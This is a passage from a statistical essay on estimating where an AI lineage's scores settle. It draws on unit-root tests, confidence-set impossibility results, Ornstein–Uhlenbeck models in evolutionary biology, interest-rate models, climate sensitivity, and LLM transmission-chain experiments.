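A critical value of 2 is right for the laboratory that chose which parents to use, because the parents' scores are fixed before the successors exist. In a lineage, each score is both the outcome of one transition and the starting point of the next, so the test ratio for a = 1 doesn't follow the usual bell curve. Even when a is 1, least squares tends to estimate it below 1, so a lineage with no correction usually appears to have some.

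David Dickey and Wayne Fuller worked out the correct distribution in the 1970s. For a map with an unknown constant c and a record of 60 transitions, the estimate of a has to be about 2.9 standard errors below 1 to reject a = 1 at the 5% level. The one-sided threshold from the normal distribution is 1.65.

Testing whether the fixed point is at a very distant level is practically the same as testing whether a = 1. As m grows, the term (1−â)m becomes much larger than ĉ, and the ratio for the expected change at m approaches the ratio for the correction rate. In the example with 60 transitions, that ratio is 2.58, which exceeds the ordinary threshold of 2 but not the Dickey–Fuller threshold of 2.9. So a record that seemed to place μ within ±2.0 is also compatible with destinations arbitrarily far away.

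The length of record that a settled lineage needs for a bounded set follows from setting K equal to the threshold:

| a | Transitions needed with a threshold of 2 | Transitions needed with a threshold of 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 36 | 76 |
| 0.9 | 76 | 160 |
| 0.95 | 156 | 328 |
| 0.99 | 796 | 1,674 |

These figures are rough and apply to a record whose estimates happen to equal the true values. Even with a = 0.8, where a disturbance shrinks by half in about three generations, an observer would need a longer lineage than any developer is likely to have soon.

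### Why no method can always give a bounded interval

No formula can produce a finite interval for μ from every record and still have those intervals contain the true value 95% of the time.

Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, proved that in a group of problems that includes inverse regression, no interval for the unknown quantity can have both a finite expected length and a confidence level above zero. The confidence level here is the lowest probability that the interval contains the true value, over every possible combination of slope, intercept and noise. In inverse regression, an analyst looks for the score at which a fitted line reaches a given height, as when finding the zero crossing in the plot of changes.

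Inverse regression treats the starting scores as fixed in advance. *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models* (Dufour, 1997) extended the result to models in which each value depends on the one before. In one of its examples, the long-run level is multiplied by one minus the retention factor, as μ is here.

A series of lineages can share the same first score and a fixed point of 1,000, or any other level, while their retention factors a get closer and closer to 1. As a approaches 1, the constant c = 1,000·(1−a) shrinks towards zero, and records from these lineages become indistinguishable from records of a random walk. A 95% confidence set must contain 1,000 for at least 95% of the records from each lineage, so it must also contain 1,000 for at least 95% of the records from the random walk.

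The same reasoning applies to every level, not only 1,000, so when the data come from a random walk, the method's interval has to include any given level at least 95% of the time. A method that always produces bounded intervals cannot do this, because some levels are so distant that its intervals almost never reach them on random-walk data. If a lineage has such a level as its fixed point and its a is close enough to 1, the interval will almost never contain its true destination.

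Dufour draws several consequences that an analyst might hope to avoid:

- Assuming in advance that a is below 1 does not help, since the lineages in the argument all satisfy that assumption.
- Corrected standard errors do not help, and neither does the ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Both still give bounded intervals.
- A valid method must have some chance of giving an unbounded set whatever the true parameters are. For a random walk this chance must be at least 95%, if the confidence level is 95%.
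- Knowing that the fixed point lies in a limited range does not remove the problem either. If it has to lie between −50 and 50, a valid 95% set for data from a random walk must span that entire range at least 90% of the time.

Fieller's method escapes the theorem because it can return an unbounded set. Franz points out that a special bootstrap, which Hwang proposed in 1995, also escapes it by resampling Fieller's test ratio instead of the estimated ratio itself. (A Bayesian interval can be bounded because it adds a prior assumption about μ, and it makes a different kind of promise.)

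The theorem concerns the worst case, and the delta method can still work well, as it does when a = 0.5 and the record has 1,000 transitions. *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions* (Hwang and Liu, 1992) discusses the same contrast in models with measurement error in the predictors, where finite intervals can have good coverage in the limit of a growing sample, but their minimum coverage is zero at any fixed sample size. How long the record must be for the delta method to work well depends on a, which the observer does not know.

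A developer who gives an interval for μ only when the data have shown that the lineage is stable loses the 95% guarantee. A set that covers the whole line always contains μ, so it counts as a success. Suppose that 90 of every 100 records from some lineage give such sets. The method then reaches 95 successes overall even if only 5 of the other 10 records give intervals that contain μ. In that case, a developer who published just those 10 intervals would be wrong half the time. Tsao (1998) showed that under some conditions the minimum coverage falls to zero when analysts use the intervals only if they are finite, and confirmed this for Fieller's sets.

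### Short records make correction look stronger

Least squares underestimates a in short records because the observer has to estimate the lineage's level from the same scores, and the estimate will fall somewhere in the middle of them. Scores that wander up and back down then appear to be returning to that level, even if nothing is pulling them back.

Maurice Kendall and, separately, F. H. C. Marriott and J. A. Pope published the size of this bias in 1954. On average, the estimate of a differs from the true value by about

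−(1+3a)/n.

With a = 0.95 and 20 transitions, this is −0.19, so the average estimate is 0.76.

Not knowing the destination causes about half of this error. *Asymptotic Moments of Autoregressive Estimators with a Near Unit Root* (Hansen, 2014) gives the bias for a map without a constant, where the observer knows the level and estimates only a. For n(1−a) = 1, as here, its figure corresponds to a bias of −1.88/20, or −0.09.

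Here is what a typical analyst would conclude from 20 transitions of a settled lineage with σ = 1, using the average estimate of a in each row:

| True a | Average estimate of a | True half-life | Apparent half-life | Reported standard error of μ | Large-sample standard error with the true a | Exact standard deviation of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
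| 0.9 | 0.72 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 0.79 | 2.24 | 1.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 13.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 4.47 | 2.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 69.0 | 3.0 | 1.07 | 22.4 | 6.86 |

The lineages in the last three rows have very different half-lives, but their average estimates of a differ by only 0.07, which is less than the standard error of any single estimate. All three seem to recover from a disturbance in two or three generations.

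At a = 0.95, the reported standard error of μ is about a fifth of what the formula gives with the true a. But the formula overstates the uncertainty when a settled lineage has such a short record. The reported standard error is still too small compared with the actual variability of the average score, shown in the last column. It is a third of that variability at a = 0.95 and less than a sixth at a = 0.99.

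The bias also affects a lineage that is still moving. If the estimated correction rate is too high, the fitted line reaches zero too soon, so the lineage appears closer to its destination than it is. A drift away from the intended value therefore tends to look as though it is about to level off.

An analyst can adjust for the approximate bias by adding (1+3â)/n to the estimate, but this corrects estimates only on average. With 20 transitions, the adjustment raises an estimate of 0.76 to 0.92 and an estimate of 0.85 to 1.03, at which the map has no stable fixed point. These two initial estimates could easily come from two records of the same lineage.

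### Errors in scoring the systems

Random scoring error, which the successor does not inherit, pushes the estimate of a down further. Suppose that each observed score is the true score plus an independent error with standard deviation ω. In a long record of a settled lineage, the estimate of a then approaches

a·s²/(s² + ω²)

instead of a.

With a = 0.95 and σ = 1, s² is 10.3. Scoring error as large as the step noise, ω = 1, reduces the apparent retention factor to 0.87, so the apparent correction rate is 0.13, nearly three times the true rate of 0.05. Unlike the bias in short records, this error does not shrink as generations accumulate, so more transitions make the observer more certain of a wrong estimate.

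The fixed point is less affected in a settled lineage, because scoring errors that average zero don't shift the average score. But the usual formula understates the uncertainty in this example, giving a standard error of 12.5/√n for μ when the correct value is 20/√n.

For a travelling lineage, the estimate of μ shifts too. In the earlier example with a = 0.95, the lineage was still 60σ above its fixed point after ten generations. If ω = σ, the fitted line tends to cross zero about 10σ too early, so the remaining distance looks like 50σ. This 10σ bias is small compared with the standard error of 43σ, but it has the same direction in every such record, so averaging several of them would not remove it.

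### An estimate with no variance

The estimated fixed point, ĉ/(1−â), has infinite variance in a finite sample, even when a is well below 1. People often describe its variance as growing without bound as a approaches 1, but this is true only of the large-sample formula, σ²/((1−a)²n).

The estimate 1−â can be arbitrarily close to zero. In the earlier example of 60 transitions with a = 0.8, if the estimate of a is normally distributed, about one record in 270 will give an estimated correction rate within 0.01 of zero. The average score change in such a record has a standard error of 0.13, and dividing an error of that size by a number smaller than 0.01 produces an error of at least 13 points. About one record in 2,700 will give an estimated correction rate within 0.001 of zero, which raises the error to at least 130 points. An error ten times as large is only about ten times as rare. Because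 large errors become rare so slowly, their contributions to the average do not add up to a finite number.

Von Luxburg and Franz note that the ratio of two normally distributed estimates has no expected value, so it makes no sense to call the ratio unbiased. Franz gives the extreme example of a numerator and denominator that are independent and both centred on zero. Their ratio follows the Cauchy distribution, for which the average of a thousand estimates is no more reliable than one estimate.

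Discarding records with â at or above 1 leaves those just below 1, which cause the same problem. An analyst who simulates lineages to check the standard error should therefore use the median error or percentiles, because the average squared error will jump whenever a simulation produces an estimated correction rate near zero, however many simulations have already been run.

For long records, the large-sample standard error still describes the spread of the great majority of estimates, but it is not the standard deviation of all of them.

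### Intervals for the retention factor

For decades, economists have studied inference about a when it is near 1, because many economic series return slowly or not at all to their earlier levels. Their results show how much we can learn about stability from a record when the method is sound.

*Confidence intervals for the largest autoregressive root in U.S. macroeconomic time series* (Stock, 1991) builds an interval from every value of a that fits the observed test ratio, using distributions calculated for values of a near 1. If a record has 100 observations and the estimate of a is 3.0 standard errors below 1, the usual interval of plus or minus two standard errors would end one standard error below 1, so the lineage would appear stable. Stock's 95% interval runs from 0.721 to 1.008, which includes both a half-life of about two generations and no return at all.

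Stock also applied the method to fourteen annual series for the American economy. For real national output, 62 years of data gave a 90% interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.04. Unemployment was the only series whose 90% interval lay entirely below 1.

A longer record doesn't necessarily settle how strong the evidence is. When 1−a equals g/n for some fixed g, K is approximately √(g/2), so knowing K requires knowing g. *Estimation and Inference with Near Unit Roots* (Phillips, 2022) explains that no estimate of g converges to its true value in this setting, even though the estimate of a converges to a. The error in â shrinks only as fast as the distance from a to 1.

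He also shows that an observer can learn roughly how quickly a approaches 1. If 1−a is proportional to n^(−α), his estimate of the exponent α converges. But near α = 1 its error shrinks like 1/log n, so going from 20 transitions to 400 would only halve it.

All these methods need some assumption about the first score. In *Initial-Condition-Robust Inference in Autoregressive Models*, Andrews, Li and Zheng (2026) tested what happens when that assumption is wrong. They simulated series of 150 transitions with a equal to 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99 and five kinds of noise, four of which had changing variance. The first score was at the fixed point, drawn from the settled distribution, or drawn from a distribution about 12 or 43 times as wide. They ran each combination 30,000 times.

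An interval that Andrews and Guggenberger proposed in 2014 had coverage close to the intended 95% for the series that started at the fixed point or had already settled. With the widely scattered starts, its coverage ranged from 24.1% to 93.5% and was 79.0% or less in a quarter of the cases. For a = 0.99, it was between 77% and 85%.

The new interval adds a term to the regression that absorbs the effect of the first score. Its coverage was between 93.5% and 95.0% in every case, whatever the starting score. When the older method was valid, the new intervals were 3.5% longer on average and at most 11% longer, a small loss of precision for someone who doesn't know how the series began. The new interval could suit an AI lineage, whose first member may be far from the level where later ones settle.

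The critical values of Andrews and colleagues also show how slowly the bell curve becomes accurate. It puts the 95% limits of the test ratio at −1.96 and 1.96. With their extra term in the regression, the correct limits are −3.66 and −0.65 at a = 1, −2.82 and 0.99 at n(1−a) = 10, and still −2.25 and 1.68 at n(1−a) = 100. With a = 0.95, n(1−a) would take 2,000 generations to reach 100.

The 2026 simulations tested intervals for a, however, not for μ. For a = 0.99 and a settled start, the new interval had an average length of 0.07 to 0.09. That is short for a retention factor, but an interval of that length can still include values of a that imply very different values of μ. Suppose it runs from 0.92 to 1, and the score is now expected to rise by 0.04 points per generation. The lineage will then settle half a point above its present score if a = 0.92, 4 points above if a = 0.99, and 40 points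 above if a = 0.999.

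## The same difficulty in evolution, interest rates and climate

Researchers in other fields also try to estimate a resting level when the pull towards it is weak. Biologists estimate the trait value towards which selection draws a group of species, financial economists estimate the level to which interest rates return, and climate scientists estimate the temperature at which the Earth would settle after a rise in carbon dioxide. Evolutionary biology is the closest of these to AI succession because it also deals with lineages.

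### The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model

Biologists usually describe the pull with the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model, a continuous-time version of the succession map:

dX = α(θ − X)dt + σ dB

X is a species' average value for some trait, such as body size. The trait moves towards the optimum θ at a speed set by the pull strength α, while random disturbances dB, scaled by σ, push it in either direction. After a time t, its expected value is

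θ(1 − e^(−αt)) + X(0)·e^(−αt).

If t is one generation, the retention factor a is e^(−α) and θ is the fixed point μ. A retention factor of 0.9 corresponds to α = 0.105, and one of 0.99 to α = 0.010. With α = 0 the trait follows Brownian motion, the continuous-time random walk.

The biological terms can mislead. Cooper, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *A cautionary note on the use of Ornstein Uhlenbeck models in macroevolutionary studies*, point out that θ is an average of the optima of individual species, and that α does not measure selection within a population. In an AI lineage, the fixed point is where the building process leads, which need not be an optimum in any sense and may not be what the developers want.

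### Living species without their ancestors

Biologists often have trait values only for living species, together with an evolutionary tree that joins them to a common ancestor. If all the species share one optimum, they have all evolved for the same time t since that ancestor, so they have the same expected trait value M:

M = θ(1 − e^(−αt)) + Y·e^(−αt),

where Y is the ancestor's trait value. Ho and Ané (2013), in *Asymptotic theory with hierarchical autocorrelation*, studied the statistics of this model on a tree. The same two statisticians reported in 2014 that θ and Y are not separately identifiable. As Cornuault (2022), in *Bayesian Analyses of Comparative Data with the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Model*, explains, infinitely many pairs of values give the data the same likelihood.

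Suppose ten generations have passed with a = 0.9, so e^(−αt) is 0.35, and the descendants have an average score of 5. An ancestor at 14.3 with a fixed point of 0 fits that average as well as an ancestor at −4.3 with a fixed point of 10.

More species would not help, since each has the same expected value. Even M can be hard to estimate precisely, because related species share part of their history and an early disturbance affects a whole branch of the tree. *Detecting adaptive evolution in phylogenetic comparative analysis using the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model* (Cressler, Butler and King, 2015) cites a proof by Ané that under Brownian motion the estimate of the ancestral trait does not converge to the true value as the number of species grows.

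An auditor who tested many current AI models descended from one base model, but not the base model, would face this problem. A developer who has scored every generation in order avoids it because they have the first generation's score.

However, the 2014 paper also reported that the data cannot locate the optimum when the pull is weak, with an estimate of α close to zero. θ then has almost no weight in the formula for M. Even if the developer knew Y and α exactly, solving for θ would multiply any error in M by 1/(1 − e^(−αt)). After ten generations, this factor is 1.5 if a = 0.9 and 10.5 if a = 0.99.

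Biologists can sometimes separate θ from Y by using a model with several optima, such as one for grazing animals and another for browsing ones. Cressler and colleagues report a condition for this from the 2014 paper: for at least one optimum, the branches under it must not form a single connected part of the tree. Species that come under the same optimum at two different times provide two group averages but add only one unknown level. Beaulieu and O'Meara's *OUwie*, a software package for fitting these models, tests the condition and warns users when it fails.

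### How a prior on one quantity shapes another

In a plot of the likelihood against θ and Y, the best-fitting pairs form a flat ridge. A Bayesian analyst can still get an answer by adding a prior for each, which limits how far the estimates can move along the ridge. But the prior for one may then determine how precise the other appears.

Cornuault illustrates this with normal priors for θ and Y, both with a standard deviation of 5. He describes the effect of the pull by ρ, the share by which it has reduced the variance of the trait compared with Brownian motion. If the data fix M exactly, the standard deviations after seeing the data are as follows:

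| ρ | Weight of the optimum in M | Standard deviation of the optimum | Standard deviation of the ancestral trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

In the second row, most of the apparent half-point precision in the optimum comes from the prior for the ancestor. If that prior's standard deviation were 50 instead of 5, the standard deviation of the optimum would be 3.4.

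The prior for α matters even more, because α determines the slope of the ridge. A flat prior can still favor a strong pull. In one of Cornuault's examples, a researcher decides that the shortest plausible half-life is about 10,000 years, which limits α to 69 per million years. The researcher then treats every value from 0 to 69 as equally likely. On a tree one million years deep, about 93% of the prior probability falls on values of α for which the pull has removed more than nine-tenths of the variance.

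The same thing can happen with the retention factor *a* of an AI lineage. A flat prior for *a* between 0 and 1 favors short half-lives, even though it looks neutral. It gives a 90% probability to half-lives shorter than 6.6 generations and only 1% to those longer than 69 generations. A short record may not contain enough evidence to outweigh this prior.

Cornuault tested the effect on 180 simulated data sets with 10, 20 or 40 species, using two priors for α from published studies. Both studies had used the same formula, but their trees differed in height, so one prior put 95% of its probability on values of ρ below 0.12 and the other put 95% on values above 0.98.

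When the data contained no pull and the prior favoured weak pull, the estimate of α reproduced the prior. Whenever the estimate of α was low, the estimate of θ also reproduced its prior, and when the estimate of α was high, the estimate of θ was concentrated near the average of the living species. The choice of prior for α could therefore determine whether the analysis appeared to locate the optimum. With 300 species and a strong pull, the analysis recovered the true α under both priors, but the estimates of θ and Y remained correlated.

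Cornuault suggests that researchers without good prior information estimate ρ, the expected trait value M and the trait variance, all of which the data can identify. To estimate θ as well, they have to assume a value for Y, which at least makes the assumption explicit.

### Finding a pull that isn't there

Biologists often test whether a trait is pulled toward an optimum before they estimate where the optimum is. The usual test is a likelihood ratio test that compares Brownian motion, which has no pull, with a single-optimum Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model. Cooper and colleagues examined how often it wrongly favours a pull. They simulated 56,000 evolutionary trees with 25 to 1,000 species and let a trait evolve on each by Brownian motion. At the conventional 5% level, the test should have wrongly favoured a pull in about 5% of cases.

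They also added small random errors to the trait values in some simulations. An error of 1% means as much extra variance as the trait would gain in 1% of the tree's height. These are the percentages of simulations in which the test favoured a pull, for trees whose species branch at a constant rate and never go extinct:

| Species | No error | 1% error | 5% error | 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
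| 25 | 9.5 | 15.7 | 31.8 | 47.8 |
| 100 | 7.8 | 25.1 | 80.7 | 95.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |

Without measurement error, the test is unreliable mainly for small trees, and the studies in their literature review had a median of only 58 species. The false-positive rate for 25 species rose to 19.1% when branching accelerated rapidly towards the present. With measurement error, larger trees make false positives more common. Plain Brownian motion doesn't fit the data in that case, but because of the error rather than a pull. A long record of AI generations could mislead in the same way if the test ignored scoring error.

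Grabowski, Pienaar and colleagues (2023), in *A Cautionary Note on "A Cautionary Note on the Use of Ornstein Uhlenbeck Models"*, replied that researchers should look at the estimated half-life and its uncertainty as well as the test result. They repeated part of the study with 1,200 simulated data sets. In the worst setting, with 25 species and a high extinction rate, the test wrongly rejected Brownian motion in 8 of 50 runs. A careful researcher would have reported a definite pull in only one of the 50, because the estimated half-life and its upper limit were both shorter than the tree's height only in that run. One run is too few to give a precise error rate, but the improvement is plausible, and Cooper and colleagues also advise researchers to check whether α is too small to matter. Grabowski and colleagues add that models which allow for measurement error largely remove the other problem.

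They also object that biologists mostly use the model to compare several optima, which Cooper and colleagues did not test. This is fair for biology, but it doesn't apply to an AI lineage that has a single fixed point. The nearest biological equivalent is a series of fossils from one lineage, which is in time order and includes early members. Biologists do use single-optimum models for such series.

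Grabowski and colleagues also accept that estimates of the optimum become inaccurate when half-lives are long, but they note that researchers can still accurately estimate the evolutionary trend under each set of conditions, even when α and θ are individually uncertain. For an AI lineage, this trend corresponds to the expected change per generation, (1−a)(μ − x), which a developer may know well without knowing μ.

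### When optima look easy to estimate

One large simulation study appears to contradict this. Cressler and colleagues fitted models to 14.08 million simulated data sets with 10 to 50 species and three optima, at −1, 0 and 1. The optima were estimated best, and the pull strength, measured relative to the tree's height, was estimated worst. Errors of more than 100% in the pull strength were common when the pull was weak or the optima were close together.

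Part of the explanation is the unit in which the error is measured. In a single settled lineage, the standard error of the fixed point is s/K, where s is the stationary spread and K is the number of standard errors between a and 1. The standard error of the correction rate is (1−a)/K, so the two errors are the same size relative to s and 1−a respectively. Cressler and colleagues measured errors in the optima against the distance between neighbouring optima, which ranged from a fifth of a stationary spread to five spreads. When optima are five spreads apart, an error of one spread is 20% of that distance. The same error is five times the tolerance of a developer who can accept an error of at most a fifth of a spread.

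The design also made the optima easier to estimate. The researchers counted estimation errors only in runs where the three-optimum model ranked first in the comparison, which rarely happened unless the optima were distinguishable. They assumed that the ancestor's trait had settled around its own optimum, which largely removes the problem of the unknown starting value. They also supplied the true tree and the true history of which optimum applied where, and describe their accuracy figures as optimistic.

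Their most useful finding for AI lineages is that researchers can often choose the right model even when its parameters are very uncertain. Model comparison depends on the height of the likelihood's peak, whereas a parameter's precision depends on how steeply the likelihood falls on either side of it. Strong evidence for a model with a pull therefore doesn't show that its estimated parameters are accurate.

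It is not always possible to tell from the estimates that they are unreliable. In one example, the true pull was weak, but the estimates suggested strong pull and well-separated optima, and a simulation check based on those estimates did not reveal the problem. Such cases were uncommon. Among data sets in which both true values were below 2, fewer than 10% gave estimates that were both above 2 and substantially biased.

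### Interest rates

Interest rate data resemble data from an AI lineage more closely, because economists observe a single series in time order. In 1977 Oldrich Vasicek modelled the short-term interest rate with the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck equation, where θ is the long-run rate and α is the speed at which the current rate returns to it. Both affect the value of bonds that mature many years ahead.

An economist with 50 years of daily rates has about 12,500 transitions, but they locate θ hardly any better than 600 monthly ones. Over a short interval Δ, the correction rate is about αΔ and the step noise is σ√Δ. A record lasting T years contains T/Δ transitions, so the earlier formula for the standard error of the fixed point becomes

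σ√Δ/(αΔ·√(T/Δ)) = σ/(α√T).

The interval Δ cancels, so more frequent observations do not help. The standard error of α, about √(2α/T), also depends on the length of the record, T, and not on the number of observations. Only σ becomes easier to estimate with more frequent data.

Short records tend to exaggerate correction, and the size of this bias also depends on the span, T. In 2009, Cheng Yong Tang and Song Xi Chen showed for the Vasicek model that the average estimate of α is too high by about 4/T.

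Suppose σ is one percentage point per year and the record covers 50 years. If α = 0.2, a half-life of 3.5 years, the standard error of the long-run rate is 0.7 points. If α = 0.05, a half-life of 13.9 years, it is 2.8 points, which gives a 95% interval more than 11 points wide. The average estimate of α in the second case is about 0.13, so the half-life appears to be only 5.3 years. (These are calculations from the model with illustrative values, not measured errors for any country's rates.)

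Testing many checkpoints between one succession and the next would be the equivalent of daily data for an AI lineage. This could reduce scoring error, but it wouldn't replace additional successions. A longer record may span changes in the fixed point itself. Fifty years of interest rates include changes in monetary policy that may have moved θ, and changes in how developers build their systems could also move a lineage's fixed point.

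Economists also have evidence besides past interest rates. The price of a ten-year bond partly reflects what investors expect short-term rates to be over the next ten years. The price also includes compensation for risk, so it does not reveal θ directly, but it gives information about future rates that the historical record lacks. Developers have no comparable market price for the future values of their systems.

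### Climate sensitivity

Climate science uses the same formula as the fixed point, c/(1−a), with very different data. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. But warming adds water vapour to the air, melts ice and alters clouds, which causes more warming. If each degree of warming leads to a further f degrees, the total is

1.2·(1 + f + f² + …) = 1.2/(1−f).

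The feedback factor f takes the place of the retention factor a, but it does not describe how one observed value depends on the previous one. Climate scientists can study the separate feedbacks through physics, satellite measurements and climate models, so they do not have to estimate f from a single time series.

Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker argued in 2007 that this formula explains why estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide, have a long upper tail. If f is estimated at 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.13, the central estimate of warming is 3.4°C. Warming is 2.0°C if f is two standard deviations lower and 13.3°C if it is two standard deviations higher. Roe and Baker concluded that better knowledge of the feedbacks would do relatively little to reduce the probability of large warming.

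In 2009 Alexis Hannart, Jean-Louis Dufresne and Philippe Naveau replied that this conclusion came from an unusual way of measuring uncertainty. They found that, with standard measures of spread, reducing the uncertainty in f reduces the uncertainty in warming almost proportionally.

The example supports parts of both arguments. Research that cut the standard deviation of f by 30%, to 0.091, would lower the probability of warming between 4.5 and 8°C only from 20% to 17%. But it would shrink the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the distribution, by about a third, from 1.8 to 1.2°C, and lower the probability of warming above 8°C from 6% to just over 1%. The claim that better knowledge helps little therefore holds only for the range just above the central estimates.

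The reply by Hannart and colleagues also applies to AI lineages, since better estimates of a narrow the range for the fixed point, but such estimates are hard to get. The 1.2°C in the climate formula comes from well-understood physics, whereas in a lineage the observer has to estimate c from the same scores as a. If the sign of c is also unknown, the long tail can extend in either direction.

Ilya Zaliapin and Michael Ghil objected in 2010 to the straight-line approximation itself. As f approaches 1, the warming predicted by the formula grows without limit, but the terms it omits are no longer negligible. For example, if warming of T degrees also produces an opposing effect of 0.05·T² degrees, total warming at f = 0.9 is 4.0°C instead of the 12°C that the straight-line formula gives, and at f = 1 it is 4.9°C instead of being infinite.

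A curved succession map would limit the drift of an AI lineage in the same way if correction grew stronger with distance from the fixed point. But correction might instead weaken with distance, and the lineage could then go further than a straight line predicts. A record confined to a narrow range of scores may not show which way the map curves. Zaliapin and Ghil also emphasised another kind of sensitivity, in which a small change can move a nonlinear climate to a different equilibrium. A lineage could do the same if its map had several fixed points.

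Climate scientists have since narrowed the range by combining different kinds of evidence. An American report in 1979 put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) still gave the same likely range in 2013. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined studies of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century and evidence from ancient climates. Their main estimate gave a 66% chance that sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9°C. The IPCC adopted a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C in 2021.

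Combining lines of evidence works because a very high climate sensitivity has to fit all of them. A value compatible with recent warming may imply that the last ice age was colder than geological evidence suggests. The gain depends on the lines of evidence having largely independent errors. Sherwood and colleagues tested how their result changed under other assumptions.

Ancient climates are especially informative because some lasted long enough for temperatures to come close to equilibrium. Recent warming shows only part of the eventual change, as does a lineage still moving towards its fixed point. AI developers have no comparable record of lineages that settled under their current building process.

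## Experiments with chains of language models

The experiments closest to AI succession pass text or training data along a chain of language models. The models don't build their successors, because researchers fix every step in advance and the models only supply material for the next one. But the chains are easy to repeat and the procedure stays constant, so an observer has a better chance of locating a fixed point in them than in a real lineage.

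### Rewriting a text fifty times

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) borrowed the transmission chain from research on human culture and added a way to estimate where the texts in a chain settle. A model receives an instruction and a text written by a person, and its output goes to a fresh copy of the same model with the same instruction. The chain ends after 50 steps. The models' weights never change, so only the text changes from one generation to the next.

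The researchers tested six models on three tasks: rephrasing a text without changing its meaning, writing a new text inspired by it, and continuing it. For each combination of model and task, they ran five chains from each of 20 starting texts, which included scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. They scored every text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

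To find where a property settles, they fit a straight line through the 100 chains of each combination:

score after 50 rewrites = I + s·(starting score)

They then calculate I/(1−s), which they call the position of an attractor, and 1−s, which they call its strength. The position formula is the estimator c/(1−a) applied to 50 steps at once. If every rewrite follows the same straight-line map, then s = a⁵⁰ and I = c·(1 + a + … + a⁴⁹), so I/(1−s) equals c/(1−a).

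A slope measured over 50 steps makes the correction look much stronger than it is in a single step:

| Retention factor per rewrite | Slope after 50 rewrites | Strength | Half-life in rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 13.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 69 |
| 0.995 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 138 |

An attractor of middling strength therefore belongs to a weakly contracting map.

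All the estimated slopes implied convergence, so every combination had an attractor in this sense. Attraction was stronger in looser tasks. It was stronger for continuing a text than for rephrasing it, by 0.22 to 0.42 (95% interval), and taking inspiration fell in between. Perez and colleagues tested whether this looseness explained the difference by asking one model for changes that ranged from "very minor" to "radical". Attraction grew with the freedom they allowed, except for length. A builder that copies its parent faithfully would resemble the rephrasing task, where the starting point matters for a long time and the fixed point is hardest to locate.

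The experiment also shows that one step can predict the long run badly. In one set of chains, Mistral-7B's text was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first rewrite, but Llama3-8B's was much less toxic after nine.

### How well the attractors are located

Suppose each rewrite adds independent noise with standard deviation σ, and the attractor lies in the middle of the starting scores. With 100 chains of 50 rewrites, the standard error of the attractor's estimated position is about 0.23σ if a = 0.9 and 1.4σ if a = 0.99. The true errors may be larger, because five chains that start from the same text share its subject and style as well as its score, and may end at similar scores for reasons not included in the regression. If chains from the same text always ended together, the 100 chains would give only as much information as 20 independent ones, and the standard errors would be more than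 twice as large.

For their main experiment, Perez and colleagues fit a Bayesian model to the estimated attractor positions and report 95% intervals for the differences between language models and between tasks, but not for the individual positions. The Bayesian model treats each estimated position as an exact observation, so a weak attractor with a poorly determined position counts as much as a strong one.

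The intervals for positivity, which is measured on a scale from −1 to 1, are informative. For example, they place Llama3-8B's attractor between 0.05 and 0.55 below GPT-3.5's. The intervals for difficulty and length are all between 5.2 and 5.6 units wide. Without any data, the difference between two quantities with independent standard normal priors already has a 95% interval 5.5 units wide, and standard normal priors are the only ones the paper describes for its model parameters. The intervals for difficulty and length therefore seem to reflect the priors almost entirely, as happened with the optimum in some of Cornuault's biological examples. The paper measures length in characters and finds that GPT-3.5 shortens texts on average while Mixtral-8x7B lengthens them, yet the interval for the difference between their attractors runs only from −3.0 to 2.5.

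The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama3-8B with 100 starting texts instead of 20. Of the 24 original values they compared (12 positions and 12 strengths), all but one fell inside or very close to the new standard-deviation intervals. This is reassuring for Llama3-8B, but that model was among those with stronger attraction. The paper reports significantly weaker attraction for Llama3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, whose positions should be harder to reproduce. The formula predicts that the positions of weak attractors move more than those of strong ones, but the paper does not analyse whether they did.

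In the second check, they estimated the attractors from the first ten rewrites and compared them by eye with the texts after 50. The scores had moved towards the predicted positions, though one predicted attractor was too far away to fit on the chart. This check is informative when attraction is strong. If a = 0.9, ten rewrites close 65% of the distance to the fixed point and 50 close more than 99%, so the final texts show where the chain settles. If a = 0.99, ten rewrites close less than 10% of the distance, and an error of 0.1 in the fitted line moves the estimated attractor by about 1. The texts after 50 rewrites still have 61% of the distance to go, so they show which way the chain is moving, but an attractor twice as far away in the same direction would pass the same visual check.

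### Signs that the map is not a straight line

Some of the results don't fit a single straight-line map. With both Llama models, the positivity of the texts ended up in two clusters. A regression line still crosses the diagonal at one point, but that point may lie between the clusters, at a level where few texts settle.

Chains that alternated between two models provide another test. When two straight-line maps with retention factors between 0 and 1 alternate, the fixed point of the pair is a weighted average of their separate fixed points, so it must lie between them. Perez and colleagues mixed Llama3-8B with Mistral-7B and found that the attractor was often, but not always, between those of the two models. In the exceptions, either some of the estimated attractor positions were wrong or a straight-line map of a single score did not describe the chains correctly.

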